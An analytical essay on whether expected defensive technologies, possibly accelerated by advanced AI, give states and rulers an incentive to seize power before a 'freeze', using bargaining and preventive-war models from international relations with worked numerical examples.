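# Racing to hold power before defensive technologies mature

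## What the argument says

A race to hold power before defensive technologies mature could follow from a technical change that makes territory, offices or resources far easier to defend than to seize. Once such a change is complete, power no longer changes hands by force, and whoever holds a position can expect to keep it, perhaps for a very long time. Anyone who sees this coming has a reason to take what they want beforehand, or to secure what they already have. A technology that would bring peace once it arrives may therefore make the years before its arrival more dangerous.

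Scholars of international relations have compared the costs of attack and defense for decades, and have separately studied states that go to war because they expect to be weaker later. Recent writing applies both lines of research to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it more likely than not that a century of technological progress would follow within about a decade of AI matching human researchers, unless governments agree to slow down. If they are right, defenses that would otherwise have taken generations to develop could appear during a single ruler's career.

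The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Defensive technology will mature, so that holding a position costs far less than taking it.
2. From then on nobody can take positions by force, and this condition lasts.
3. The actors who matter foresee this while they still have time to act.
4. A position is therefore worth more to whoever holds it when the defenses arrive than it is worth today, and the time for taking it is limited.

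Conclusion: actors who want more than they have, or who doubt that they can keep it, have a reason to move early.

Whether anyone races to hold power depends on what people expect of defensive technologies, and they can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about whether those technologies will mature.

### The terms, with an example

Upland and Lowland are two hypothetical neighboring states. Upland holds a border province that yields 10 units of revenue a year. The border is unsettled, and whoever holds the province has a one-in-ten chance of losing it each year, so an owner keeps it for ten years on average and collects about 100 units. Lowland leaves the province alone because taking it would cost 150 units.

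Now both governments learn that automated fortifications will be ready on both sides of the border in five years, and that an attack will then cost 5,000. If Lowland holds the province when they are ready, it will collect 10 units a year for as long as the fortifications work, which comes to 500 in fifty years or 1,000 in a century. Valuing distant revenue less than revenue today shrinks these figures but still leaves the secure province worth more than the contested one. An attack that costs 150 has become attractive, although the province, the two armies and Upland's intentions have not changed. Lowland also has a reason to attack late in the five years, because if it attacks at once, it has about a 41 percent chance of losing the province again before the fortifications are ready.

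In the story, Upland is the *holder* and Lowland is the *challenger*. The *offense-defense balance* compares the resources needed to take a position with those needed to hold it. *Defense dominance* is when holding takes so many fewer resources that even weak holders keep what they have, as they would behind the fortifications. The *freeze* is the day the fortifications are ready, after which nobody can change the distribution of power by force. The *window* is the five years before the freeze.

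The fortifications in the story protect both states at about the same time, which is *two-sided maturity*. If Lowland could not afford any, there would be *one-sided maturity*, and the threat to Lowland would extend beyond losing a province it never owned, because Upland could attack at will and retreat behind its walls. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the nuclear version, in which a nuclear-armed state with truly effective missile defense could strike first without fear of retribution, even if some of the enemy's weapons survived.

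*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea of a single offense-defense balance. It uses three fictitious countries, one of plains, one of mountains and one of long coasts, to show that the difficulty of attacking depends on who is attacking whom, and where. This is right, and it means that the windows for seizing power close at different times for different places and kinds of attack. Control of a mountain province may freeze decades before control of a port does, and a government may be safe from armies while its computer networks are still vulnerable. This doesn't defeat the race argument, which only requires a freeze for the particular position that someone wants.

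### Where the freeze comes from

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for taking seriously the possibility that the distribution of land and power could freeze. The essay disputes the view that the effects of anything people do now will disappear over the very long run. History seems to support that view, since conquest has redistributed land and power so often that early holdings left little trace, but MacAskill replies that conquest could stop. Under defense dominance, even fairly weak parties can hold their territory against stronger ones. The distribution could freeze without any single country dominating, because a stable balance among many powers would also preserve the starting shares. The initial allocation would then matter far more than it did when force kept revising it. Holders might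 still trade or give away what they have, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first. MacAskill's main example is the settlement of other star systems.

MacAskill acknowledges that past periods of defense dominance were temporary. Castles and trench warfare favored defenders for a time, and then new offensive weapons overcame them. A later period could last if society reached what he calls technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which it has discovered essentially everything it could, because no one could then invent a new weapon to overcome existing defenses. But defense would have to be ahead both before and at that point, and technological maturity could also leave offense ahead. MacAskill presents lasting defense dominance as something advanced technology could bring about, but he does not argue that it probably will.

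A freeze might start out temporary, though. MacAskill also describes how a short hold on power could grow into *lock-in*, in which some state of affairs, such as who rules, becomes stable for a very long time. He has in mind leaders of a world government who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty. If a ruler behind temporarily superior defenses could do the same, an advantage of a decade or two would be worth racing for, and the record of castles and trenches would be less reassuring.

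MacAskill describes the freeze, but he does not infer that people would race to hold power before it. His essay is about what would persist and has little on how people would behave while they waited. He comes nearest to describing a race when he discusses rulers. He writes that rapid technical change would give those in power strong incentives to secure their position, that longer lives would raise the reward for doing so, and that people who declined to entrench their own values would risk being ruled one day by people with worse ones. These reasons to entrench oneself apply in any period and involve no deadline. MacAskill and Moorhouse do describe a deadline in one sentence, about one case. They write that a leading military power that expects others to develop effective missile defense might come under pressure to strike before it loses the upper hand. Even there, the leading power fears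 losing an advantage, which is somewhat different from fearing a distribution of power that nobody can ever revise.

Comparisons of settled conditions tend to favor strong defenses, with good reason. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and modest arms deter them. As offense gains, welfare falls and later partly recovers. One can accept all of this and still worry about the transition between balances. If life is peaceful and easy to defend after the distribution of power freezes, that is one more reason to secure a large share of power beforehand.

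### Who would move, and why

Suppose Upland is happy with its province. It is then a content holder, and the freeze suits it. Its only worry is what Lowland might do before the fortifications are finished, so it would like them finished sooner, though that also leaves Lowland less time to hesitate. Lowland is a dissatisfied challenger. It may have been patient for years because it could always try later, and the freeze removes that option.

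The argument also applies within a state, where the position at stake is control of the government. A ruler who wants to consolidate power already holds that position, but generals, courts, voters or rivals in his own party could still remove him. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters who can abandon them, and that a completely loyal automated army and police force would end this dependence. The ruler's opponents therefore have to act before he has such a force. Defenses can also protect a constitution against its ruler. In his follow-up essay for Forethought, *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to refuse requests that would help a coup. A would-be autocrat has to act before such safeguards work, so he and his opponents can both see the same years as their last chance.

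Attacks during the window can also have different motives. A state makes a *preventive attack* because it expects the balance to be worse later, and a *preemptive attack* because it thinks the other side is about to strike. *Preventive War*, by the political scientist Jack Levy, adds that preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want a war now to avoid the risk of one on worse terms later. If Lowland invades because the fortifications are coming, its attack is preventive. If Upland sees Lowland's troops gathering and strikes first, its attack is preemptive, and it would have preferred not to fight.

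Levy uses "preventive war" narrowly, for a forceful military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. His definition excludes a coup or a claim on unowned resources, even though the same "better now than later" reasoning lies behind them. Lowland's invasion also fits the definition awkwardly. In Levy's account, a declining state fears losing its bargaining leverage, facing growing demands from a stronger adversary, and perhaps fighting later under worse conditions. Under two-sided maturity, Lowland loses an opportunity but need fear none of these, since its own territory becomes as safe as Upland's. Under one-sided maturity, it faces all of them. Findings about preventive war should therefore apply much better to defenses that protect one party than to defenses that protect everyone. The general term "defensive technology" makes this distinction easy to miss.

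### What would defeat the argument

The argument fails if there is no lasting freeze, if nobody expects one, or if nobody can gain by moving early.

Several writers doubt the freeze. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI as often favoring attackers, because cures lag behind engineered pathogens and an attacker on critical infrastructure needs to find only one vulnerability that the defenders overlooked. It also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American Cold War program to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced an impermeable shield despite heavy investment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that some future technologies will be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against, in which case speeding up defenses may be hopeless. These are serious doubts about safety from destruction, but they bear less directly on whether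 positions can change hands, since a pathogen can kill a population without giving the attacker its territory. Nuclear weapons already make destruction easy while conquest remains difficult. Still, a party that can destroy can also threaten, and a holder that gives in to threats loses its position.

Power may also shift without conquest. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of MacAskill's essay, wondered whether long-lived institutions with conflicting values would keep competing in something like natural selection. Secure borders would not prevent this, because one state could still outgrow the other. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, doubts the underlying theory more generally. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety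 tend to make others less safe, and that they almost always compete as a result. If he is right, a shift toward defense would calm them less than the idea of a freeze suggests.

None of this prevents a race if people believe in the freeze anyway. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the fear that advanced AI could build a leak-proof missile defense and so neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart such a system and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They add that worries about a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to attack in a crisis. A mistaken belief in the freeze may be the worst case, because the parties would suffer the harms of the race without gaining lasting security.

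Expecting defensive technologies to mature is not enough to make an actor race, however. The Forum post on the offense-defense balance criticizes a "cult of the defensive", people who trust new technology to make conflict infeasible and costly. As the post describes them, they expect something like a freeze and conclude that they can relax. To race, an actor has to see the coming defenses as a deadline as well as a protection.

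It also needs something to gain, and the argument is most sensitive to the details of the case here. A holder may be content with what it has, and a challenger may expect to get a fair share by negotiation. The attack may also cost too much. If taking the province cost Lowland 2,000 instead of 150, invading would not be worth it even for a century of revenue.

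## When acting before the freeze pays

Lowland's decision about the border province was easy to work out because it held none of the province and was sure of winning. Most challengers already hold part of what they want and might lose a fight for the rest, so their calculation must include the share they already hold and their chance of winning, as well as the cost of attacking and the value of the prize.

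### The attack condition

Two parties share a prize that yields one unit a year. The challenger holds a share x. If it attacks, it wins the whole prize with probability p and otherwise loses its share. Either way, it also suffers a one-off loss c, measured in years of the whole prize's yield. V is the present value of holding the whole prize from now on, in the same units.

Attacking is worth pV − c on average, and leaving things alone is worth xV. So attacking pays if

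(p − x)V > c

The left side is the extra share that fighting would bring on average, multiplied by the value of keeping it. A freeze raises V, so it can change the decision even if p, x and c stay the same.

V depends on how patient the challenger is and how safe the position is. The discount factor δ measures patience as the value today of one unit that arrives next year. Suppose δ is 0.98 and whoever holds a position has a 20 percent chance of losing it each year. This year's unit counts in full, next year's counts 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784, the following year's counts 0.784 squared, and so on. V is the sum, 1/(1 − 0.784), or about 4.6. Once nobody can lose a position, only the discounting remains, and V is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50.

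Without a freeze, a challenger with x = 0.3, p = 0.5 and a cost of c = 5 gains 0.2 × 4.6, or about 0.9, which is far less than the cost. With a freeze, it gains 0.2 × 50 = 10, twice the cost. The table shows the intermediate cases.

| Yearly chance of losing a position | V | Gain from attacking | Does it pay at a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.9 | No |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.7 | No |
| 5% | 14.5 | 2.9 | No |
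| 2% | 25.3 | 5.1 | Barely |
| 1% | 33.6 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 0% | 50 | 10 | Yes |

With these numbers, the defenses have to be very good before an attack pays. Even cutting the yearly risk from 20 percent to 5 percent is not enough. But the freeze need not last forever. Thirty years of complete safety followed by a return to the 20 percent risk gives a V of just over 25, which is enough to make the attack pay. The challenger also need not be sure that the freeze is coming. If it gives a permanent freeze a 45 percent chance and expects the 20 percent risk to continue otherwise, its average V is again about 25.

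### What the condition leaves out

The comparison above depends heavily on treating the cost as a one-time loss. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, similarly compares a state's share of the status quo with a winner-take-all war, but in his model a state that fights bears the cost in every later period. The future then multiplies the cost as much as the gain, so the multiplier cancels out. For a risk-neutral state, attacking is worthwhile if p − x exceeds the yearly cost, whatever V is. In the example, a yearly cost of 0.1 would make the attack worthwhile with or without a freeze, and a yearly cost of 0.25 would rule it out either way.

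Real wars impose both one-time and ongoing costs. An army loses its tanks once, but a conqueror may have to police a hostile population for generations. A challenger that mostly fears the ongoing costs has little reason to care whether a freeze is coming.

The condition also assumes that an even chance of everything is as good as a certain half. Powell allows for states that value each further slice of territory less than the one before, and attacking may not pay for such a state at any V. If a share is worth its square root, a secure 0.3 is worth about 0.55 and an even chance of the whole prize is worth only 0.5, so no freeze would make this challenger attack. The temptation to attack is therefore strongest for actors who want everything, or who want something they cannot enjoy in part. Control of a government is often like that, since an opposition leader in exile holds a share close to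 zero.

The example also makes attacks look less attractive than they are by assuming that a defeated attacker loses its whole share, while defeated states often keep most of their territory. However, the condition makes attacks look more attractive by comparing them only with leaving things alone, ignoring any bargain in which the holder gives up part of the prize to avoid a fight.

### Patience and long lives

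V rises with patience as well as with safety. An actor with a discount factor of 0.9 would value a permanent hold on the prize at only 10 years' worth, so the attack would gain it 2 and cost it 5. Even with a perfect freeze, the attack in this example is worthwhile only if the discount factor exceeds 0.96.

Caring more about the future can make conflict worse when winning today brings a lasting advantage. In repeated dealings it usually makes cooperation easier, because people who will meet again can punish cheating, but a party that has lost everything cannot punish anyone. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed in a model of conflict over time that the waste from conflict can grow as the parties put more weight on the future. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) attributes this to the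 way advantages compound. If doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow as well, a war can bring a permanent advantage that a peaceful settlement forgoes. Neither result needs a freeze, but a freeze is the extreme case because it makes the advantage from a single victory permanent.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos also found that the waste increases with the potential growth of the parties' resources. The attack condition shows why growth and a freeze are a bad combination. If the prize grows by 1 percent a year, V rises from 50 to about 98 under a freeze but only from 4.6 to 4.8 without one, because the owner will probably lose the prize before it grows much.

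Two laboratory experiments support the claim about patience, though neither involves defenses. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two sides that share a prize in every period and must keep paying for arms to protect their shares. If they fight, they destroy part of one period's prize, but the winner then holds everything and never has to arm again. Fighting is the better choice when the discount factor exceeds the amount destroyed divided by the sum of that amount and both sides' arms spending.

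In an experiment testing this, 72 students in Los Angeles each chose between splitting a prize of 100 points and leaving it to a random draw. The wording never mentioned war. Each side spent 30 points on arms either way, and choosing the draw destroyed 30 points of the prize. The chance that a game would go on for another round took the place of the discount factor, and its critical value was one third. When there was no further round, students chose the draw 27 percent of the time, although it earned 5 points on average and splitting earned 20. They chose it 63 percent of the time when the chance of another round was one half, and 66 percent when it was three quarters.

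Whether there was a future mattered a great deal, but its length mattered much less. The difference between 63 and 66 percent could easily be chance, even though the average advantage of the draw grew from 15 points to 75. Part of the temptation in this design comes from never having to buy arms again. That part would shrink after a two-sided freeze, because modest arms would be enough for everybody.

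Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested another reason for fighting, that the opponent will become much stronger after the first round. The player who would become weaker could accept an offered division of the resource or reject it and enter a costly lottery for all of it. Once players had some experience, they rejected 51 percent of first-round offers when the chance of continuing was 0.3 and 63 percent when it was 0.7, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .08). The difference was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where the rates were 45 and 61 percent. In theory, nobody should have chosen the lottery when the chance of continuing was 0.3, but players did so about half the time, so something besides concern for the future was influencing them.

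For a ruler who wants power only for himself, the risk of death counts the same way as the risk of overthrow. If he has a 5 percent chance of dying each year, his V is 14.5 even when nobody can remove him, as in the third row of the table, and the attack does not pay. If medicine abolished aging, his V would return to 50 and the attack would pay. Without a freeze, a cure for aging would raise V only from about 3.9 to 4.6, because somebody would probably overthrow him long before he got the benefit.

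This calculation underlies MacAskill's point, in his essay for Forethought, that longer lives would raise the reward for staying in power. He adds that rulers with indefinite lifespans could act from self-interest alone, without an ideology they hoped would outlive them, and that superintelligent advisers could explain exactly how to keep power. Longer lives would change the incentive less for a dynasty or a party with a doctrine, which already plans beyond its leader's death. For an individual ruler to have this incentive, he only has to believe, before the freeze, that he will live to see the treatment.

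A longer life also gives a plotter more to lose, which MacAskill does not discuss. Suppose that a failed attack ends in execution, and that a year of ordinary life is worth u on a scale where a year of holding the whole prize is worth 1. The yearly gain from attacking then falls from p − x to p − x − (1 − p)u, which in the example reaches zero when u is 0.4. A general who would enjoy an ordinary life at least 40 percent as much as supreme power has no reason to gamble, and a longer life makes the gamble worse for him. Indefinite lifespans would therefore strengthen the incentive to attack mainly for people who care very little for life without power, or who expect to survive a failure.

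### Moving under an uncertain deadline

In the cases so far, the freeze begins as soon as the attack succeeds. If the freeze is still years away, a successful attacker has to hold the prize until then, which is why Lowland had a reason to attack late. If the attacker wins the prize five years before the freeze and has a 20 percent risk of losing it each year, V is about 18, so the attack would gain 3.6, too little to be worthwhile. Three years before the freeze, V is about 26.5 and the attack is just worthwhile. A holder that knew the date of the freeze would therefore know when to be most on guard.

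Nobody is likely to know the date on which a technology will mature. A challenger that waits may improve its chances, perhaps by arming, but it may also find that the window has closed. Let λ be the chance that the window closes before the next period. If it does close, the challenger keeps its share x. Leaving aside the cost of attacking and one period's discounting, the challenger should wait only if

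(1 − λ) × next period's p + λx > today's p

Suppose the challenger's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and its share is again 0.3. If λ is 0.1, waiting is worth 0.54 + 0.03 = 0.57, compared with 0.5 for acting now, so it should wait. If λ is 0.4, waiting is worth 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48, so it should act now. The two choices are equal when λ is one third. A challenger with a share of 0.45 loses less if it misses the window, so for it the choices are equal when λ is two thirds. If the chance of winning will not rise, a challenger with p above x gains nothing by waiting.

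Including the losses from fighting, c, changes the answer, because a challenger that waits and finds the window closed avoids them. With V = 50 and c = 5, attacking today is worth 25 − 5 = 20. Waiting with λ = 0.4 is worth 0.6 × (30 − 5) + 0.4 × 15 = 21, so the challenger should wait. It should attack today only if λ exceeds one half, and discounting the next period by 2 percent barely changes that threshold. The simple rule, which omits these losses, overstates the case for acting early when fighting is destructive. It is most accurate for moves that involve little fighting, such as claiming something that nobody defends.

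In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied the similar choice of when to use a cyber weapon that may expire. Such a weapon often depends on a software flaw that the target does not know about. Using the weapon can reveal the flaw, but the target may also find and repair it while the owner waits. Axelrod and Iliev describe the weapon by two probabilities. Its *persistence* P is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner does not use it now, and its *stealth* S is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner does. The stakes vary from period to period. The owner knows the current stakes and how often high stakes occur, but not when they will occur.

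The best policy is to pick a threshold and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. If q is the chance that they do, G the average stakes when they do, and δ the discount factor as before, the value R of the weapon satisfies

R = q(G + δSR) + (1 − q)δPR

The first term covers periods in which the owner uses the weapon, and the second covers periods in which it holds back. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the trade-off with stakes set by the roll of a die, a discount factor of 0.9, and stealth at half of persistence. With persistence of 0.1, the owner should use the weapon whatever the roll. With persistence of 0.8, it should wait for at least a 3, and if the weapon never expires unused, it should wait for at least a 4. Stealth has the opposite effect. If persistence stays at 0.8, the owner should wait for at least a 3 when stealth is 0.1, but use the weapon at every opportunity when stealth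 is 0.7. Their main result is that waiting is better when stealth is low, persistence is high, and the largest stakes are rare and far above the usual ones.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model of cyber conflict, persistence is the chance that a capability left unused will still work later. An approaching freeze lowers persistence, which favors acting soon. Stealth is the chance that a capability will still work after it is used. An invasion or a coup has almost no stealth, because everyone notices it and the loser rarely gets a second try, and that favors patience. The cyber attacker waits for higher stakes, while the challenger before a freeze waits for better odds. Axelrod and Iliev also assume that the stakes do not depend on the date, but a position becomes worth more as the chance to take it runs out, which adds to the pressure to act just before a freeze.

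Axelrod and Iliev's example closest to a freeze is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, so it probably had low persistence, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes would also fall, because delaying Iran's enrichment program would be worth much less once Iran could build nuclear weapons. All three considerations favored early use, and they think Stuxnet was used early.

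Governments do not always time such moves this well. In 2010 China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It cut off exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain, whom Japan released within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China should have saved the threat for something more important.

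These cases illustrate the model but do not test it very hard. China's army went on using its hacking tools for everyday espionage when the stakes were modest. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that it may have expected the tools to expire soon, or some targets not to notice. When both expectations have to be estimated after the event, it is hard to find a case that the model could not fit.

Their analysis of the trade in software flaws is more useful here. As more people search for flaws, the target is more likely to learn of any particular flaw, so persistence falls and owners should use their weapons sooner and for lower stakes. Faster research on defenses would likewise make a challenger's window less persistent by raising λ. Axelrod and Iliev also warn potential targets not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake, because an attacker may be saving its best weapons.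 For the same reason, a lack of attempts during the window is weak evidence that nobody intends to act.

### Who has no reason to move

Some actors should not attack, however large V is. If a holder's share x is larger than its chance p of winning everything, then (p − x)V is negative, and a larger V makes attacking worse. The other party in the example holds 0.7 and would win half the time. If it attacked under a freeze, it would lose 10 in share and another 5 from the fight. When two parties agree about their chances, at most one can be tempted to attack, because their shares add up to one and so do their chances. But they may disagree. If each holds half and believes it would win 65 percent of the time, both will think attacking is worthwhile under a freeze.

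An actor whose share is only slightly below its chance of winning also has no reason to move, because the gain would not cover the cost. In Powell's model, neither state uses force when the existing division is close to what war would produce, and the probability of war generally rises as the gap widens. Shares therefore need not be equal to be safe. A division of 90 to 10 gives nobody a reason to fight if the weaker side would win one time in ten. A freeze narrows the margin, though. In the example, attacking pays only if the gap exceeds c/V, which is 0.1 under a freeze. Without a freeze, c/V is more than 1, so even a challenger that had nothing and was certain to win would not attack.

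The actors to worry about are therefore those whose strength has outgrown their share of territory and influence. Powell's model holds the balance of strength fixed, so it cannot show how such gaps arise, but uneven economic growth is an obvious cause. A state that has grown quickly without gaining a matching share would expect a freeze to make its disadvantage permanent.

A large share gives its holder a reason not to fight only if the freeze will protect that share. If defensive technologies mature for only one side, the party holding 0.7 might expect that side to be its rival. If its own share remained exposed to a 20 percent yearly risk, that share would be worth 0.7 × 4.6, or about 3.2. Fighting now for an even chance at the whole prize would be worth 20, after subtracting the cost of fighting.

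## Why the parties may fail to settle instead

The attack condition compares fighting with not fighting, but the parties can also make a deal in which the holder gives up part of the prize and the challenger agrees not to attack. Fighting destroys some of the prize, so the two sides together have more to divide if they settle first.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats the failure to settle as the central puzzle about war. In his example, two players can split $100 however they agree, or each pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. The gamble is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon proves that a deal both sides prefer to fighting exists whenever fighting is costly, neither side has a taste for gambling, and the prize can be divided finely enough.

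The challenger in the previous section, here called Lowland, held 0.3 of a prize worth 50 under a freeze and expected 20 from attacking. Upland holds the other 0.7. If fighting would also reduce Upland's payoff by 5, Upland expects 20 from a war too. A secure share of 0.4 is worth 20, so both sides would rather accept any division that gives Lowland between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. To avoid a war, Upland would only have to give up slightly more than a tenth of the prize.

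Both parties would accept any share for Lowland from p − c/V to p + c/V. Without a freeze, c/V is more than 1, so either party would rather give up everything than fight. With a freeze, the range covers only a fifth of the prize. A higher V therefore makes a deal harder to find but never rules one out, so it cannot explain a war by itself.

Fearon finds two plausible obstacles to a deal. Each government may know things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to misrepresent. Or the parties may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them will later have reason to break it. He uses the commitment problem to explain preventive war. A rising state has every reason to offer concessions, now and later, so that a state expecting to decline does not attack it. But no authority above the two states can make the rising one keep its promises once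 it is strong.

### How large a shift breaks the deal

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in strength must be. Two players divide a prize that yields one unit a year, and player 1 is growing stronger. Neither can bind itself to a future division, and either can fight at any time. Powell's symbols are:

- δ is the discount factor, as before.
- B is the present value of the whole prize forever, 1/(1 − δ), which is 50 when δ is 0.98.
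- M1(t) and M2(t) are the amounts that players 1 and 2 can lock in by force in year t, meaning what each can expect on average if it fights then.

Bargaining fails if

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side is how much more player 1 can lock in next year than this year, and the right side is what the players would save by not fighting.

The condition follows from the best offer player 1 can make. To keep player 2 from fighting in year t, player 1 can hand over that year's whole yield, which is one unit, and promise payments from the next year on. Player 2 will believe only promises that leave player 1 with at least M1(t+1), because player 1 could get that much by fighting. The best believable offer is therefore worth 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)], and player 2 fights if M2(t) is larger. Since 1 + δB equals B, rearranging gives the condition.

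Powell's idea of force includes invasions, coups, civil wars, and policies that a government writes into institutions so rigid that its successors cannot undo them.

For a war, he assumes that the winner takes the whole prize for good and that fighting destroys a fraction d of it. Player 1 would win with probability p this year and with probability p + Δ from next year on. If the players are very patient, bargaining is sure to fail when

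Δ(1 − d) > d

In the example, the two losses of 5 add up to a fifth of the prize of 50, so d is 0.2. The chance of winning then has to shift by more than 0.25. If δ is 0.98 and the chances start out even, the threshold rises to about 0.27.

### When the defenses protect one side

Powell's model describes the case in which defensive technologies mature on only one side. Suppose that only Upland can build the automated fortifications, and that they will raise its chance of winning a war against Lowland from 0.5 to 0.9 next year. Attacking now is worth 20 to Lowland. From next year on, Upland could get 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 36 by force, so it would never leave Lowland more than 14. Even if Upland gives up this year's whole yield, the best offer Lowland can believe is worth 1 + 0.98 × 14, or about 14.7. Lowland therefore attacks, even though both sides would be better off if Upland could commit to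 an even split.

Upland could not fix this by handing over land now, because it could take the land back later from behind its walls. A missile defense that only one nuclear power had would put its rival in Lowland's position. But if the fortifications raised Upland's chance of winning to only 0.7, the best believable offer would be worth about 22.6, and Upland and Lowland could settle.

It is less clear how quickly the shift has to happen. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, describe the standard view that it must be rapid, because parties who can keep adjusting their bargain as strength shifts can avoid war. Krainin (2015) argues that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist. Extending the calculation above to several years shows how. If Upland's chance takes five years to reach 0.9 and Upland hands over the entire yield in each of those years,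 the offer is worth about 17.5, still less than 20. If the rise takes nine years, the offer is worth just under 20, and if it takes ten, the offer is worth 20.6. A rise of little more than four percentage points a year can therefore be too fast for a settlement if everyone expects it to continue for nine years.

Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after some delay. In the example, Lowland could collect concessions for a few years and attack later in the window.

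Nobody knows how many wars fit this account. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a statistical test needs a measure of how strong leaders expected their rivals to become, but the usual data record how strong the rivals were. The study builds an empirical model to address this problem. Expectations about a technology that does not yet exist would be even harder to measure.

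### Bargaining over the defenses themselves

Powell's players divide the prize but cannot bargain over their future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not give up some of that strength to reassure its rival. In his model, two states bargain twice over a territory and also over military resources, and how they divide the resources determines who would win a war in the next round. War never happens in this model, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. Upland could reassure Lowland by building thinner fortifications, or by sharing the designs so that the defenses protected both.

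Chadefaux gives several examples of states limiting their own power. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held his navy to two-thirds of the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's, and the two signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 with Japan, France and Italy. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. These cases show that a rising power will sometimes give up strength, though the Washington signatories also saved a great deal of money, and it is hard to say whether they would otherwise have fought. Chadefaux adds that states often restrain themselves without negotiating because they foresee the alarm they would cause, so the known cases understate how common restraint is. That is plausible, but it means almost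 any war that did not happen could be counted as evidence for the theory.

Defensive technology may suit this kind of bargain because governments decide whether to build it, and so can offer not to. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts such decisions with economic growth. In the 1980s Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States, but Americans did not see them as a security threat. By contrast, an Iranian decision to acquire nuclear weapons would transform Iran's position even though its economy was not catching up.

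But Chadefaux concedes that some capabilities cannot be divided finely enough. A state with one nuclear weapon is in a very different position from a state with none, so a partial concession may be too small to reassure the rival or large enough to endanger the state making it. Strong defenses are likely to have this problem. Lowland may not tolerate Upland's fortifications unless they have a deliberate gap, which may make them useless to Upland.

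### When the defenses protect both sides

Powell does not consider a two-sided freeze, but his condition can be applied to one. After the freeze, neither party can take anything from the other, so each can lock in exactly what it holds. Upland therefore reduces the amount it can lock in later by handing over part of the prize now. Under one-sided maturity, handing over land would not reduce that amount, because Upland could always take the land back.

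Suppose the freeze is a year away. If Upland keeps its 0.7 of the prize, it can lock in 35 after the freeze, compared with 20 now. The left side of Powell's condition is 0.98 × 35 − 20 = 14.3 and the right side is 50 − 40 = 10, so bargaining fails. If Upland transfers a tenth of the prize before the freeze, it can lock in only 30. The left side then falls to 9.4, so bargaining can succeed, and the fortifications will protect Lowland's new land too. The same holds for any division that gives Lowland between 0.4 and 0.6.

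A settlement depends on Upland handing over the land before the freeze, because afterward Lowland could do nothing about a refusal. For the same reason, Upland cannot buy peace with a long series of yearly payments, as a rising state might in an ordinary negotiation.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev ask how fighting can solve the commitment problem that caused a war unless one state destroys the other. Yet 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total victory. A two-sided freeze would also remove this difficulty. If a war began during the window, the arrival of two-sided defenses could end it, because any line the armies had reached would then be secure.

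Even parties that settle have a reason to arm, because the terms depend on each side's chance of winning a war. If Lowland's chance rises by 0.1, the least it will accept rises by a tenth of the prize. That tenth is worth 5 under a freeze and about 0.5 without one, so a freeze gives both parties a much stronger reason to arm during the window, even if neither intends to fight. Powell shows that the burden of arming can itself cause a war, when very patient states would lose less by fighting than they spend on deterring each other. An approaching two-sided freeze weakens this motive for war, because spending can fall once the fortifications are ready.

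### Where a two-sided freeze does not help

Rivals may fail to settle because they cannot divide the prize, as when two generals both want to be president. Fearon doubts that prizes are often indivisible by nature, because rivals can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars between families by allocating construction contracts by lottery. But nobody seems to have proposed that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne, whose dispute set off the Franco-Prussian War, alternate as king. Fearon attributes this to domestic conventions that would have made the arrangement unworkable.

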